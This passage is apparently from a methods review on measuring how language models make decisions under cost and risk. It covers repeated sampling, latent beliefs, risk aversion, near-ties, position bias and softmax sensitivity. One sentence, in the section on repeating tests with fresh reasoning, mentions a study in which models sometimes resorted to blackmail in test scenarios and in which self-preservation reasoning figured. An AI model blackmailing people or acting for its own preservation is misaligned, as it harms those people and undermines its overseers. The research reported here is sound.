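That experiment collected 20 answers per model to each description. With only one answer to each, a tester can mistake chance for an effect of wording, a problem that *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) compares to a known error in experimental psychology. If a system acts in half of its runs regardless of wording, single answers to two wordings will differ half of the time. The tester should therefore run each wording repeatedly and compare how often the system makes each choice.

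A difference in choice shares doesn't show what the wording changed. In a vote, one description may lead a model to expect more of the others to cooperate, which would be a change of belief, or to give more weight to its own risk. Distinguishing the two requires a measure of belief that doesn't depend on any single wording.

### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder obtained such a measurement in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. Three of their sixteen questions about each case asked how likely the event was: as a number, on a five-point scale from very unlikely to very likely, and as a choice between five ranges. The other thirteen asked for a decision. One of these gave no guidance about costs, and the remaining twelve presented each of four cost ratios in three ways. At a ratio of 9, the kidney prompts were:

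- **Threshold:** screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 10%.
- **Costs:** a false negative costs 9 times as much as a false positive.
- **Bet:** gain 9 points if the patient has the disease and lose 1 point otherwise.

Their statistical model gives each case a single hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1, the latent belief. The stated probability varies around $z$, which fixes the scale. The chance of acting in each decision prompt depends on the log-odds of $z$:

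$$\ln\frac{\Pr(\text{act})}{1-\Pr(\text{act})} = a + b\,\ln\frac{z}{1-z}$$

Each prompt has its own $a$ and $b$, but the latent belief is the same for all sixteen answers about a patient. The system's threshold for a prompt is the probability at which it acts half the time, where the log-odds of $z$ equal $-a/b$. Suppose $b=1$ for both the cost prompt and the bet prompt at a ratio of 9, with $a=2.2$ for the costs and $a=1.1$ for the bet. The system then follows the stated costs correctly, with a threshold of 0.10, but needs a much higher probability, 0.25, before it will bet.

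The researchers fitted the model on about two thirds of the cases. In other cases, they used the three likelihood answers to predict the thirteen decisions, and the decisions to predict the likelihood answers. For the most capable models, the predictions explained about 60 to 90% of the variation in the answers they had held back.

Decisions under a wording left out of the fitting were predicted by assuming that the same formula applies to every wording and that the choice depends only on the distance between the latent belief and the stated threshold. These predictions were much worse for the weaker models than for the most capable ones. The weaker models' choices still rose with the latent belief, but a tester would need examples of each wording to know where their choices switch.

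Smolin and Wilder also checked whether a single hidden number per case was too simple. A system might react separately to how likely a disease is and how frightening the patient's description sounds, and a second number could capture that. Adding a second number barely changed the predictions for any of the nine models in any of the three domains.

Fitted thresholds, which Smolin and Wilder plotted for three models, show the effect of the wording. The thresholds for GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three, were close to the instructed values and largely agreed across the three wordings. Qwen3 32B followed the instructions less closely, and Gemma 3 4B less closely still. In the weaker models, thresholds differed systematically between prompts that should have had the same threshold.

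Smolin and Wilder suggest from these results that even weaker models have degrees of belief, but may not hold them directly as probabilities. This offers another explanation for some of the contradictions that Yamin and colleagues counted as misapplied costs. If a model states a probability of 0.60 but chooses as if it were 0.30, its choices will contradict its stated belief even though it weighs the costs correctly. If the thresholds are off by a similar amount in all three wordings, the stated probabilities may be on the wrong scale. If they are off in only one wording, that wording is the more likely cause.

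The kidney version of the cost prompt also doesn't state that correct decisions cost nothing, so a system that counts the cost of every test will use a threshold of $1/r$ instead of $1/(r+1)$. These thresholds are 0.50 and 0.33 at a ratio of 2, but differ by less than 0.003 at a ratio of 19. If the gap between the cost and threshold prompts shrinks in this way as the ratio rises, that would suggest the system interpreted the costs differently rather than misapplied them.

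### Why a higher threshold for bets may not be an error

Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to act under the other two wordings. Smolin and Wilder point out that this could be risk aversion and take no position on whether it is irrational.

A system is risk-averse if each extra point is worth less to it than the one before. Suppose a system has 5 points and maximises the expected logarithm of its total. If it accepts a bet at a ratio of 4, it ends with 9 points if it wins and 4 if it loses. Winning raises the logarithm by $\ln(9/5)=0.588$ and losing lowers it by $\ln(5/4)=0.223$, so the system should accept only if the probability of disease is above $0.223/(0.223+0.588)$, or 0.28. The threshold would be 0.20 if it maximised expected points.

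| Points gained if the patient is sick | 2 | 4 | 9 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for expected points | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Threshold for expected logarithm | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

This system is a strict expected-utility maximiser, because the theory lets utility be any function of the points. The other two prompts would not reveal its risk aversion, because the threshold prompt gives the rule and the cost prompt gives how bad the errors are relative to each other, which fixes the ratio of utilities. A risk-averse system could therefore have the right thresholds for those two prompts and a higher one for the bet, as in the example with thresholds of 0.10 and 0.25.

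But the same pattern could come from a habit of advising people against gambling, or from a failure to work out what the bet implies. Yamin and colleagues' framings offer a way to distinguish these explanations. Take a system that has 1,000 and again maximises the expected logarithm of its total. It should risk 100 for a net gain of 400 only if the probability of winning is at least 0.24, and it should pay a premium of 100 to insure against a loss of 500 if the probability of that loss is above 0.15. A system that maximises expected money has a threshold of 0.20 for both. Risk aversion therefore raises the threshold for betting and lowers the threshold for insuring, whereas a general reluctance to act would raise both. Describing the bet as a trading contract with the same payoffs should weaken the effect of a dislike of gambling, but not that of risk aversion.

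The belief-conditional decision error counts all such choices as mistakes. That is fair when the prompt asks for the option with the better expected value, as the reasoning prompts did. The short-answer prompts for insurance and bets gave only amounts of money, so a risk-averse system could break the rule without doing anything unreasonable. In this example, though, risk aversion changes the choice only for beliefs between 0.15 and 0.24. Moderate risk aversion can't explain contradictions in a quarter to a half of all decisions. (A model may also respond differently to the same payoffs when the prompt calls them gains or losses, which is a separate departure from the theory.)

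### Repeating the test with fresh reasoning

Smolin and Wilder found that about half of the variation in the probabilities stated for a patient depended on the preceding reasoning, which affects how a tester should repeat a test. They sampled five assessments of each patient and five probabilities after each assessment. They adapted this design from Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Thought Branches* that a single sample of reasoning is not enough to explain a model's decision, since the model could have produced many others.

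Answers that follow the same reasoning are therefore partly copies of one another. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, use a standard formula for the effect of this on error bars. If $R$ answers share a group and a fraction $\rho$ of the variance lies between groups, treating the answers as independent understates the variance of the average by a factor of

$$1+(R-1)\rho$$

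Zhou and colleagues found that naive intervals for repeated attempts at the same programming problems were too narrow by a factor of 2.05, close to the formula's prediction of 1.99. The same formula applies to answers grouped by reasoning. With five answers per stretch of reasoning and $\rho=0.5$, the correct variance is 3 times the naive one, and the correct interval is about 1.7 times as wide.

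Suppose the tester wants the average probability that a system gives one patient. Single answers have a standard deviation of 0.10, half of the variance comes from the reasoning, and she can afford 25 answers:

| Stretches of reasoning | Answers after each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0.072 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.035 |
| 25 | 1 | 0.020 |

Sampling 25 answers after one stretch of reasoning takes little compute, but the standard error is more than three times as large as when the system reasons afresh for each answer. The tester should therefore have the system reason again on every run. If she has several answers from each stretch of reasoning, she should resample whole stretches within each patient. The figure of one half comes from only two models at a temperature of 1, with 30 cases per domain, so she should estimate it again for any other system.

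A system's written reasoning does not reliably show the source of an error. A system might write that missing the disease would be terrible and then order the test, but the sentence need not have influenced the choice. Macar and colleagues measured this kind of influence by resampling the text that follows a sentence. They found that sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether a model resorted to blackmail in scenarios where models sometimes do.

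Smolin and Wilder also replayed the same stretch of reasoning before each of their sixteen questions, so that every answer started from the same assessment. In the screening problem, the tester could have the system assess the patient before it sees any costs, then copy that assessment into separate conversations that ask for a probability, a decision at a ratio of 2 and a decision at a ratio of 4. She would compare these answers with those from runs in which the system sees the costs before it starts to reason. If it wrongly orders the test at a ratio of 4 only when it has seen the costs first, the costs are probably changing its assessment of the patient. If it also makes this mistake after the copied assessment, the more likely source is how it applies the costs or reads the wording.

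## Testing choices between nearly equal options

Most of the tests so far use problems in which one option is clearly better. Near the decision threshold, a wrong choice loses little expected utility, and the tester checks whether the system treats the two options as nearly equal.

At a cost ratio of 9, a patient with a 0.10 probability of disease is an exact tie, because holding back and ordering the test both have an expected cost of 0.90. At 0.11, holding back costs 0.99 and testing costs 0.89, so testing leads by 0.10. At 0.30 it leads by 2.00. Treating the options at 0.11 as close could mean any of these:

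- The system orders the test in about half of its runs.
- A small improvement to the other option reverses its choice.
- The system reports a small difference when asked, or is willing to leave the decision to somebody else.

### Which agents show which kind of closeness

Suppose the clinic offers a rebate of 0.20 for testing the patient, whatever the result, or the same rebate for holding back. The table shows what four agents would do with the patient at 0.11. The noisy maximiser has a sensitivity of 4. The indifferent agent is a strict maximiser with a cost ratio of 8.09, so its two options tie exactly at 0.11.

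| Agent | Share tested | With rebate for testing | With rebate for holding back | Accurate report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict maximiser | 100% | 100% | 0% | testing is better by 0.10 |
| Noisy maximiser | 60% | 77% | 40% | testing is better by 0.10 |
| Indifferent agent | anything | 100% | 0% | equally good |
| Agent unable to compare the options | anything | unchanged | unchanged | no ranking |

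Only the noisy maximiser has to test about half the time. An indifferent agent may test every time out of habit, so a system can regard the options as equal without testing half the time. An agent that can't compare the options may choose at random, so testing half the time doesn't show that a system regards them as equal.

For a strict maximiser, the size of the rebate is a better measure. The smallest rebate that reverses its choice equals its preferred option's lead, which is 0.10 when the probability is 0.11 and 2.00 when the probability is 0.30.

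A maximiser's willingness to defer depends on how the decision is then made. If a specialist will find out whether the patient is sick, deferring saves the whole expected cost of the better option. This saving is largest at the tie, where it is 0.90, but it is still 0.70 at a probability of 0.30, where the options are far apart. If a fair coin decides, deferring adds half the difference between the two options' expected costs, or 0.05 at a probability of 0.11, so a strict maximiser should never pay for the coin flip. A prompt that offers deferral therefore has to state who or what decides and with what information.

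### The small-improvement argument

Philosophers including Ronald de Sousa, Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang have used small improvements to argue that some options can't be ranked. Someone may have no preference between a career in law and a career in music. If the two were equally good for her, a law career with slightly better pay would be better for her than the music career. If she still has no preference when the law career pays slightly more, the two original careers were not equally good, although neither was better.

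*Preference Reasoning in Matching Procedures* (2017) distinguishes indifference, which is the information that two options are equally preferred, from incomparability, which is a lack of information about how they rank. Whether real incomparability exists is disputed. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) assumes that a slight change to one of two incomparable outcomes can leave them incomparable, then combines this with other principles to argue that outcomes cannot be incomparable in a strong sense.

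A weakness of the argument that matters for testing is that the person may be unsure which career is better, or the improvement may be too small for her to notice. Duncan Luce pointed out in 1956 that people can't taste one extra grain of sugar in a cup of coffee, though they can taste a spoonful.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models incomparability as a conflict between several utility functions in one agent. In the screening problem, a system might have one set of costs with a ratio of 5 and another with a ratio of 15. At a probability of 0.11, holding back is better by 0.34 under the first set, and testing is better by 0.76 under the second. A rebate of 0.20 for either option doesn't change which option is better under either set. The same option is better under both sets only if the rebate is above 0.34 for testing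 or above 0.76 for holding back.

A noisy maximiser with very low sensitivity would also hardly respond to a small rebate, so the tester should try several sizes. The noisy maximiser's share changes gradually as the rebate increases, starting with the smallest. The agent with two sets of costs should show no change until the rebate reaches 0.34 or 0.76, when its share should jump.

This only works if the agent doesn't settle the conflict in some other way. The same paper notes that people may combine their competing utilities by weighting them. An agent that gives equal weight to cost ratios of 5 and 15 makes the same choices as a maximiser with a ratio of 10, so a prompt that forces a choice won't reveal the conflict.

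### Letting the system answer "equal" or "cannot say"

A prompt can offer one answer for options the system ranks equally and another for options it does not rank. *Mind the Gap* (2026) did this with moral dilemmas by adding "Equal" and "Depends" to the two actions. It excluded both answers when ranking the models' preferences and reported their frequency separately. In a test of near-ties, those frequencies are the main result, and the tester should not combine the two answers.

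Models may not use such answers well. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models a person's ranking of individual items and asked which of two bundles that person would prefer. For some pairs, neither bundle was better item by item, so the ranking didn't determine the answer. All four models almost always chose the bundle with the highest-ranked item, even when it contained only that item and the other bundle contained 20. They seldom mentioned that they were assuming the person would prefer it.

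Offering the answer "there is not enough information to decide" made the models report missing rankings more often. But on one kind of question, it also led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose that answer when the ranking did determine the correct one. These questions were about another person's preferences, so they test whether a model can recognise a missing ranking, not whether its own preferences have gaps. In the screening test, the tester should include clear cases with the same four answers, to check whether a system uses "equal" only near the tie.

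### Finding the switching point

Options that are tied in the prompt may not be tied for the system. Suppose the prompt's tie is at a probability of 0.10, but the system is a noisy maximiser with a sensitivity of 4 that acts on a cost ratio of 12. Its own tie is at 1/13, or 0.077, so at 0.10 it orders the test in 77% of runs. The tester first has to find the probability at which the system switches between ordering the test and not ordering it.

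The experimenter can use a grid of closely spaced probabilities, such as 0.04 to 0.16 in steps of 0.02, or an adaptive search, which uses each answer to choose the next problem. With a strict maximiser, she can halve the interval each time. If the system declines to test at 0.02 and tests at 0.30, she tries 0.16, then 0.09 or 0.23, and after five answers the interval is narrower than 0.01. With a noisy maximiser, this method can fail badly, because a single mistaken answer confines the rest of the search to the wrong half of the interval. At a sensitivity of 4, the system makes this mistake at 0.16 in 8% of runs, declining to test when it should.

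A staircase procedure avoids this problem. The tester lowers the probability by 0.01 each time the system tests and raises it by 0.01 each time it does not. The probability moves towards the level where both choices are equally common, then stays near it.

Once she has an estimate of the switching point, the tester collects new answers:

1. She places problems on both sides of it, for example at 0.07, 0.09, 0.11 and 0.13 if the system seems to switch at 0.10.
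2. She presents each problem in both option orders and looks at the orders separately.
3. At the estimated tie, she adds a small rebate for testing in one version and for holding back in another.

At an exact tie, a noisy maximiser with a sensitivity of 4 should order the test in 60% of runs when a rebate of 0.10 applies to the test, and in 40% when the same rebate applies to the other option. The tester needs about 97 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A strict maximiser should move to 100% and 0%. The tester uses both rebates because a system might order the test more often whenever the prompt mentions a rebate, regardless of which option it applies to.

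*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* checked that a switching point exists by comparing a fixed investment portfolio with a series of others that ran in small steps from a worse one to a better one. All twelve models changed from preferring the fixed portfolio to preferring the alternative somewhere along the series. However, a model could also pass this check by switching back and forth.

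### Position bias can look like indifference

A tendency to pick the first option listed is most likely to decide the choice when the options are nearly equal, because there is little difference in value to outweigh it. When it does decide the choice, each option is chosen 50% of the time, averaged over both orders.

The portfolio study measured how often seven open models chose the same position in both orders:

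| Pair of portfolios | Same position chosen in both orders | Average strength of preference after correcting for order (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| One has a higher return and less risk | 0% | 6.1 |
| One has a higher return but more risk | 14% | 4.2 |
| Equal in estimated utility | 42% | 1.8 |

The bias was always present, but it changed the choice only when the preference was weak. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that models judging other models' answers also show the strongest position bias when the answers are similar in quality. The bias grew in all four portfolio models that the researchers asked to reason first, and in one of them it changed direction.

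A tester can separate the preference from the bias if she can measure the log-odds of choosing an option in each position. Call them $\ell_1$ when testing comes first and $\ell_2$ when it comes second. The preference for testing raises both, while a preference for the first position raises $\ell_1$ and lowers $\ell_2$ by the same amount:

$$\text{preference} = \frac{\ell_1+\ell_2}{2}, \qquad \text{position bias} = \frac{\ell_1-\ell_2}{2}$$

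Suppose a system orders the test in 99.9% of runs when that option is listed first and 2% when it is listed second. The average share is 51%, which looks like indifference. The log-odds are 6.91 and −3.89, and their average, 1.51, measures the preference without the order bias. It corresponds to a share of 82%. The correction needs accurate log-odds, which are hard to get from sampled answers when a share is close to 0 or 1. With 100 runs, the tester couldn't distinguish 99.9% from 99%, and using 99% would lower the corrected share to 59%. The method works best with open models, whose internal scores give the probability of each answer directly.

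*The Format is the Filter* (2026) applied the same kind of correction to judges with five possible verdicts, from "A much better" to "B much better", including a tie. It also tested the judges by having them compare an answer with itself. DeepSeek gave a tie verdict in 95.8% of these tests, although it had a small bias towards the second position in ordinary comparisons.

Two identical options are a useful control because they are an exact tie whatever the system's utilities are. The result depends heavily on whether the system can declare a tie. In the portfolio study, where models had to choose A or B, most chose one label nearly every time when the portfolios were identical. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) allowed ties, and the judges called every identical pair a tie. But the order of the answers did affect their verdicts when only one answer displayed citations. A system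 can therefore pass this control and still have a position bias when the options differ.

Biases in opposite directions can also cancel out in the average. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) chose whichever option came first in both orders for 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second in both orders for 4.2%. The net bias towards the first position was fairly small, yet only 64.8% of verdicts stayed the same after the swap. The tester should therefore count how many choices stay the same, as well as calculating the average bias.

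Wording can create a false tie in the same way. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) compares two judges that each choose candidate A half the time. One chooses at random under every wording, while the other always chooses A under half of the wordings and always B under the rest. The second judge's even split is a false tie, because its answer to any one wording never changes. When the researchers lowered the sampling temperature of the model Qwen3.6-27B to zero, its repeated answers to the same prompt became almost identical, but its verdicts depended more on the wording. Near a tie, a low temperature can therefore replace visibly varying answers with consistent ones that a rewording would reverse.

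### Predicting ties instead of finding them

A tester can't confirm that a system splits its choices evenly at a tie if she defines the tie as the probability at which the system acts in half of its runs. Any system whose share of runs in which it acts rises smoothly from 0% to 100% passes through 50% somewhere, whatever causes the increase.

Chance makes this worse, because searching a grid for the level with a share closest to one half favours levels that happened to come out even. On a problem where the true share is 60%, the system will choose to test in exactly 10 of 20 runs about 12% of the time. She needs new runs at the chosen level to estimate the true share.

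The remedy is to predict the tie from choices made at other stated cost ratios. Suppose the implied cost ratio is 5 when the prompt states 4, and 20 when it states 19. A straight line through these points on logarithmic scales predicts an implied ratio of about 10.3 when the prompt states 9, so the tie should be at a probability of 0.089. The tester records this prediction before she collects any answers at a stated ratio of 9. If the share is then close to one half at 0.089, clearly lower at 0.07 and clearly higher at 0.11, the expected-cost account has passed a test it could have failed. The prediction of one half also assumes that the system has no default that breaks ties, so she should check the probabilities on either side.

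A tester can also make a prediction without estimating costs. If a system is indifferent between A and B and between B and C, it should be indifferent between A and C, even if it has never seen that pair. This doesn't follow if the system instead finds A and B incomparable and B and C incomparable, because C might be a slightly improved version of A, which the system would prefer to A.

Accurate predictions of choices overall don't guarantee accurate predictions of ties. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, the accuracy of predictions for held-out choices ranged from 0.889 to 1.000 across models and types of outcome. Fitted utilities can reach such accuracy by predicting the clear cases correctly, even if they are wrong about which pairs are close. A tester interested in ties should calculate the errors separately for pairs with nearly equal fitted utilities.

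In the portfolio study, the average strength of preference in pairs with equal estimated utility was still 1.8, which corresponds to choosing one option 86% of the time. These pairs could not have been exact ties for every model, because all the models received the same menus even though their estimated aversion to risk differed almost fourfold.

### People's choices near a tie

In 1951, Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee published one of the first laboratory measurements of utility. Harvard undergraduates and National Guard members repeatedly chose whether to risk five cents on a dice game similar to poker, while the experimenters varied the prize. A typical participant's acceptance rate rose gradually over several cents of prize money, rather than jumping from zero to 100% at a particular prize.

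Mosteller and Nogee treated the prize at which a participant accepted a bet half the time as the point of indifference. They constructed a utility curve for each person from these points, and avoided circularity by using it to predict the person's choices in more complicated bets. The predictions were moderately successful.

Graded choice can be deliberate rather than the result of error. Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva (2017) asked people the same question several times in a row and told them in advance that it would be repeated. Most participants still gave different answers, mainly when neither option was clearly better. Forgetting or a change of taste is unlikely to explain this over so short a time. Some participants also paid a small amount to have a coin decide, which suggests that some people split their choices on purpose. Neither strict maximisation nor a logit model with purely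 random errors would explain paying to do so.

A language model that answers in separate conversations can't spread its choices across them in this way, because no conversation has access to the others. Any variation in its choices comes from random sampling of the text or from a decision to randomise within a single conversation. A tester repeating Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment would have to ask all the questions in one conversation.

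### Gambles with equal expected value

Expected value is the average amount of money an option yields. Two options with equal expected value look like a tie, and Marks and Vollberg (2026) included many such pairs in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*. They mainly studied how models rate the feelings that gains and losses would cause, but they also had nine models choose between a sure amount and a 50:50 gamble, with stakes of up to £12. The table shows how often each model took the gamble when each choice had its own prompt.

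| Model | Gamble has higher expected value | Lower | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 99.9% | 0.2% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 2.6% | 27.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 97.2% | 8.6% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.9% | 5.6% | 26.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.3% | 10.0% | 38.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.5% | 10.8% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.9% | 53.6% | 56.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.0% | 21.2% | 22.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 31.9% | 22.8% | 10.8% |

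Eight of the nine models took the gamble in well under half of the cases where the options had equal expected value. This is not evidence against expected-utility maximisation, because such options are tied only for an agent that values every pound equally.

An agent that has £20 and maximises the expected logarithm of its money values a 50% chance of £12 the same as a sure £5.30, because $\sqrt{20\times 32}=25.30$. It therefore always chooses a sure £6 over the gamble. For the gamble to tie with a sure £6, the prize would have to rise from £12 to £13.80.

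The point at which two options tie can differ greatly between models. The portfolio study fitted the utility $\mu-\beta(\sigma^2+\mu^2)$, where $\mu$ is the expected return in per cent, $\sigma$ is its standard deviation, and $\beta$ measures risk aversion. For a model with $\beta=0.004$, about the value for GPT-4o mini, a portfolio with a standard deviation of 30% needs an expected return of 13.5% to be as good as one whose expected return and standard deviation are both 10%. For Ministral 3, with $\beta$ of about 0.011, it needs about 24%.

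Aversion to risk may not explain all of the gamble results. GPT-5-nano took almost every gamble with a higher expected value than the sure amount, and the researchers had designed many of the gambles to be only slightly better or worse than that amount. The agent with £20 would refuse an even chance of winning £10 or losing £9, even though its expected value is positive. GPT-5-nano looks more like an agent that calculates expected values and takes the sure amount when they are equal. In a version about buying stocks, it bought every time the expected value was positive and never in the 184 cases where it was zero. The small-improvement test could separate the two explanations. Adding a few pence to the prize should be enough to make GPT-5-nano gamble if it was only breaking a tie, while a substantial aversion to risk would require a larger increase.

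The equal cases also combine many different gambles, so a share of 38% doesn't show that the system varied its choice on any one of them. It could have always taken some gambles and never taken others. The amount of randomness may not be comparable between models either. Marks and Vollberg requested the same temperature for every model, but some models accept only their default setting, and the service did not report which temperature it applied.

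Earlier answers in the prompt also affected Kimi K2.5's choices. When the prompt included its previous ratings and choices, the model took only 73.9% of the better gambles and 26.1% of the worse ones. This is another reason to start a new conversation for each problem when measuring choices near a tie.

### Whether models repeat their choices more than people do

Nanyang Technological University's *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions* reports that language models vary far less than people when they repeat a decision. It summarises a paper by Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, which compared GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with human participants in an auction and an inventory task.

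In the auction, 40 simulated sellers per model each set a minimum price in 60 rounds. Average profit per round was between 32.8 and 34.5 for both people and models, so many different prices were about equally good. People's prices varied much more than the models' prices, with a standard deviation of 23.2 compared with 7.6 to 11.7. Repeating the whole experiment gave nearly identical results, with correlations above 0.99, and changing the temperature made little difference.

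This fits the idea that models choose more sharply, but it isn't a test of near-ties. The sellers chose a number from 0 to 100, and the standard deviation also reflects differences between people and reactions to the number of bidders. If people were perfectly consistent but used different strategies, their choices could still have a large standard deviation.

According to the university's summary, models react sharply to minor changes, often more than people do. But in the auctions, the models' average prices stayed between 20 and 26 as the number of bidders rose from four to ten, while people's rose to nearly 40.

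Not all models have low noise, either. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) fitted a measure of consistency to choices in a gambling task. One GPT model and DeepSeek were highly deterministic, while other models varied more, as people did. Ge and colleagues found that reasoning models were generally more decisive and more consistent than conversational ones. People, however, became more decisive but less consistent when lists of past outcomes replaced stated probabilities.

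### When a sharp choice is a fault

Suppose a patient's risk is equally likely to be 0.08 or 0.14, depending on a laboratory value that has not arrived. The average is 0.11, so at a cost ratio of 9 a strict maximiser always orders the test. Expected utility depends only on the average probability here, so uncertainty about the risk does not justify varying the choice.

If the risk is 0.08, not testing is better by 0.20, and if it is 0.14, testing is better by 0.40. A system would therefore be wrong to report that the patient clearly needs the test. Waiting for the laboratory value would lower the expected cost from 0.89 to 0.79. A good answer would recommend the test if the decision has to be made now, say that its advantage is small, and recommend waiting if the delay costs less than 0.10. An evaluator who records only the choice can't distinguish this answer from an overconfident one.

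Unstable estimates cause a different problem. Yamin and colleagues found that repeated estimates varied by about ten times the difference between 0.10 and 0.11, so a system may firmly recommend testing in one run and not testing in the next. The user sees only one recommendation and can't tell how easily it could have been the opposite.

A system can also favour one of two nearly equal options too strongly because it relies on a single feature. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested 17 models as shopping agents in more than 80,000 trials. The models treated customer ratings as nearly decisive, although ratings often correlate poorly with more objective measures of quality. The researchers suggest that the agents apply a hierarchy of rules in which price matters less when a rating is available.

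In the extreme case, such a system would choose a kettle rated 4.6 over one rated 4.5 whatever their prices, so it has near-ties only when the ratings are equal. The small-improvement test can detect this if the tester improves one feature at a time. Cutting the price of the second kettle from £40 to £20 would not change the choice, but raising its rating from 4.5 to 4.7 would reverse it. A tester who changed only the price might conclude that the system could not compare the kettles, when it actually ranks them by rating.

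## Estimating how sharply choices follow expected utility

Two systems can switch at the same probability of disease and still differ in how often they choose the worse option near it. The softmax rule describes that difference with one number. For two options it is the logit model, which also served to infer cost ratios, written here with noise instead of sensitivity:

$$\Pr(\text{act}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\text{gap}/\text{noise}}}$$

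The noise is 1 divided by the sensitivity, so the noisy maximiser with a sensitivity of 4 has a noise of 0.25. The table shows how often a system acts at four levels of noise.

| Expected-cost gap | Noise 1 | Noise 0.25 | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50% | 52% | 55% | 88% |
| 0.10 | 52% | 60% | 73% | >99.9% |
| 0.50 | 62% | 88% | 99% | >99.9% |
| 2.00 | 88% | >99.9% | >99.9% | >99.9% |

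With more than two options, the probability of choosing each is proportional to $e^{EU/\text{noise}}$, and sensitivity is $1/\text{noise}$. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, proves that the best option's share always rises with sensitivity, but that a middling option's share may rise before it falls. If three options have expected utilities of 0, 0.8 and 1, the middle one gets 33% of choices at a sensitivity of 0, 37% at 1 and 2% at 20. A system that starts to defer more often may have become more sensitive, even if deferring is only its second-best option.

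### What sensitivity adds to a count of correct choices

Suppose two systems each make 100 choices, 50 with a gap of 0.10 and 50 with a gap of 2.00. Each chooses correctly 90 times. System D makes its ten mistakes at the small gap and System E makes its ten at the large one. Fitting the softmax rule by maximum likelihood gives a sensitivity of 13.9 for D and 0.77 for E.

The estimates differ because, under the rule, a mistake is much stronger evidence of noise when the gap in expected utility is large. A system with a sensitivity of 4 should choose the worse option 40% of the time when the gap is 0.10, but only 0.03% of the time when it is 2.00.

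The total expected cost of the mistakes also separates the systems, at 1 for D and 20 for E. But that total depends on which problems the tester included, whereas a sensitivity predicts choices at other gaps. Those predictions need checking. A sensitivity of 0.77 implies that E would get only 52% of the small-gap problems right, but it got all 50 right. Something other than softmax noise must explain its mistakes, such as a refusal to order the test when the stated costs are very high.

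### Separating noise from the scale of utility

Multiplying all the costs by ten leaves the decision threshold unchanged but makes the gap in expected cost between acting and not acting ten times as large. At a noise level of 0.25, the system acts 60% of the time when the gap is 0.10 and 98% of the time when it is 1.00.

A tester can't estimate both the noise and the size of the costs from choices alone, which is why the logit fit yielded only a cost ratio. The tester has to fix one of them by convention. The screening examples set the cost of a false positive to 1. Helzner sets the utility of the worst outcome to 0 and that of the best to 1.

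Sensitivities are comparable only under the same scaling convention. At a cost ratio of 9, the worst outcome in the screening problem has a cost of 9, so rescaling to the range from 0 to 1 divides every gap by 9. The system's sensitivity of 4 then becomes 36, although its choices have not changed. At a cost ratio of 19, it becomes 76. For this reason, Helzner compares sensitivities only between tests that share the same outcomes.

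### Scaling the stakes

To examine the scale problem experimentally, the tester can multiply both stated costs by ten and check whether choices become sharper. The prompt has to give amounts, such as 10 points for a needless test and 90 for a missed case, because "nine times as costly" gives only a ratio, which stays the same when both costs are multiplied. She uses one patient whose probability of disease is just above the threshold of 0.10 and one whose probability is just below it.

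| System | Original costs: share tested at 0.11 and at 0.09 | Costs times ten: share tested at 0.11 and at 0.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax with fixed noise | 60%, 40% | 98%, 2% |
| Softmax with noise that grows with the stakes | 60%, 40% | 60%, 40% |
| Strict maximiser with varying probability estimates | 60%, 40% | 60%, 40% |
| System that tests more when numbers are larger | 60%, 40% | both higher |

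With only the patient at 0.11, the extra testing by the system in the last row would look like choices that follow expected utility more sharply. Including the patient at 0.09 lets us distinguish the two.

The strict maximiser in the third row estimates each patient's risk with random error (standard deviation 0.04). It tests whenever the estimate exceeds 0.10, and multiplying both costs by the same factor doesn't move that threshold. Stakes-scaling can therefore help show where graded choice comes from. If choices sharpen as the stakes rise, at least some of the noise is in how the system compares the options. If they don't, the noise may be in its beliefs, or the system may reduce the two costs to a ratio before it compares anything. The tester can repeat the experiment with the probability stated in the prompt, which should remove most of the noise in beliefs.

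If multiplying all the costs by the same factor leaves the choice shares unchanged, this is not evidence against expected utility, because the multiplication doesn't change which option is better. Raising the costs should make choices sharper only if the noise stays fixed, which is an added assumption.

### Reading choices from token probabilities

With some language models, the tester can measure sharpness without repeating the prompt. At each step, a model computes a score, or logit, for every token it could write next. (A token is a word or part of a word.) The probability of token $i$ is

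$$P(i)=\frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

where $u_i$ is its score and $\tau$ is the sampling temperature. This is the softmax rule again, with scores in place of expected utilities and temperature in place of noise. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* uses this match to treat the scores for the answers "A" and "B" as utilities. For seven open models, the researchers read the scores directly after a prompt that offered two investment portfolios. For five closed models they relied mostly on repeated answers, usually 20 to 50 per prompt.

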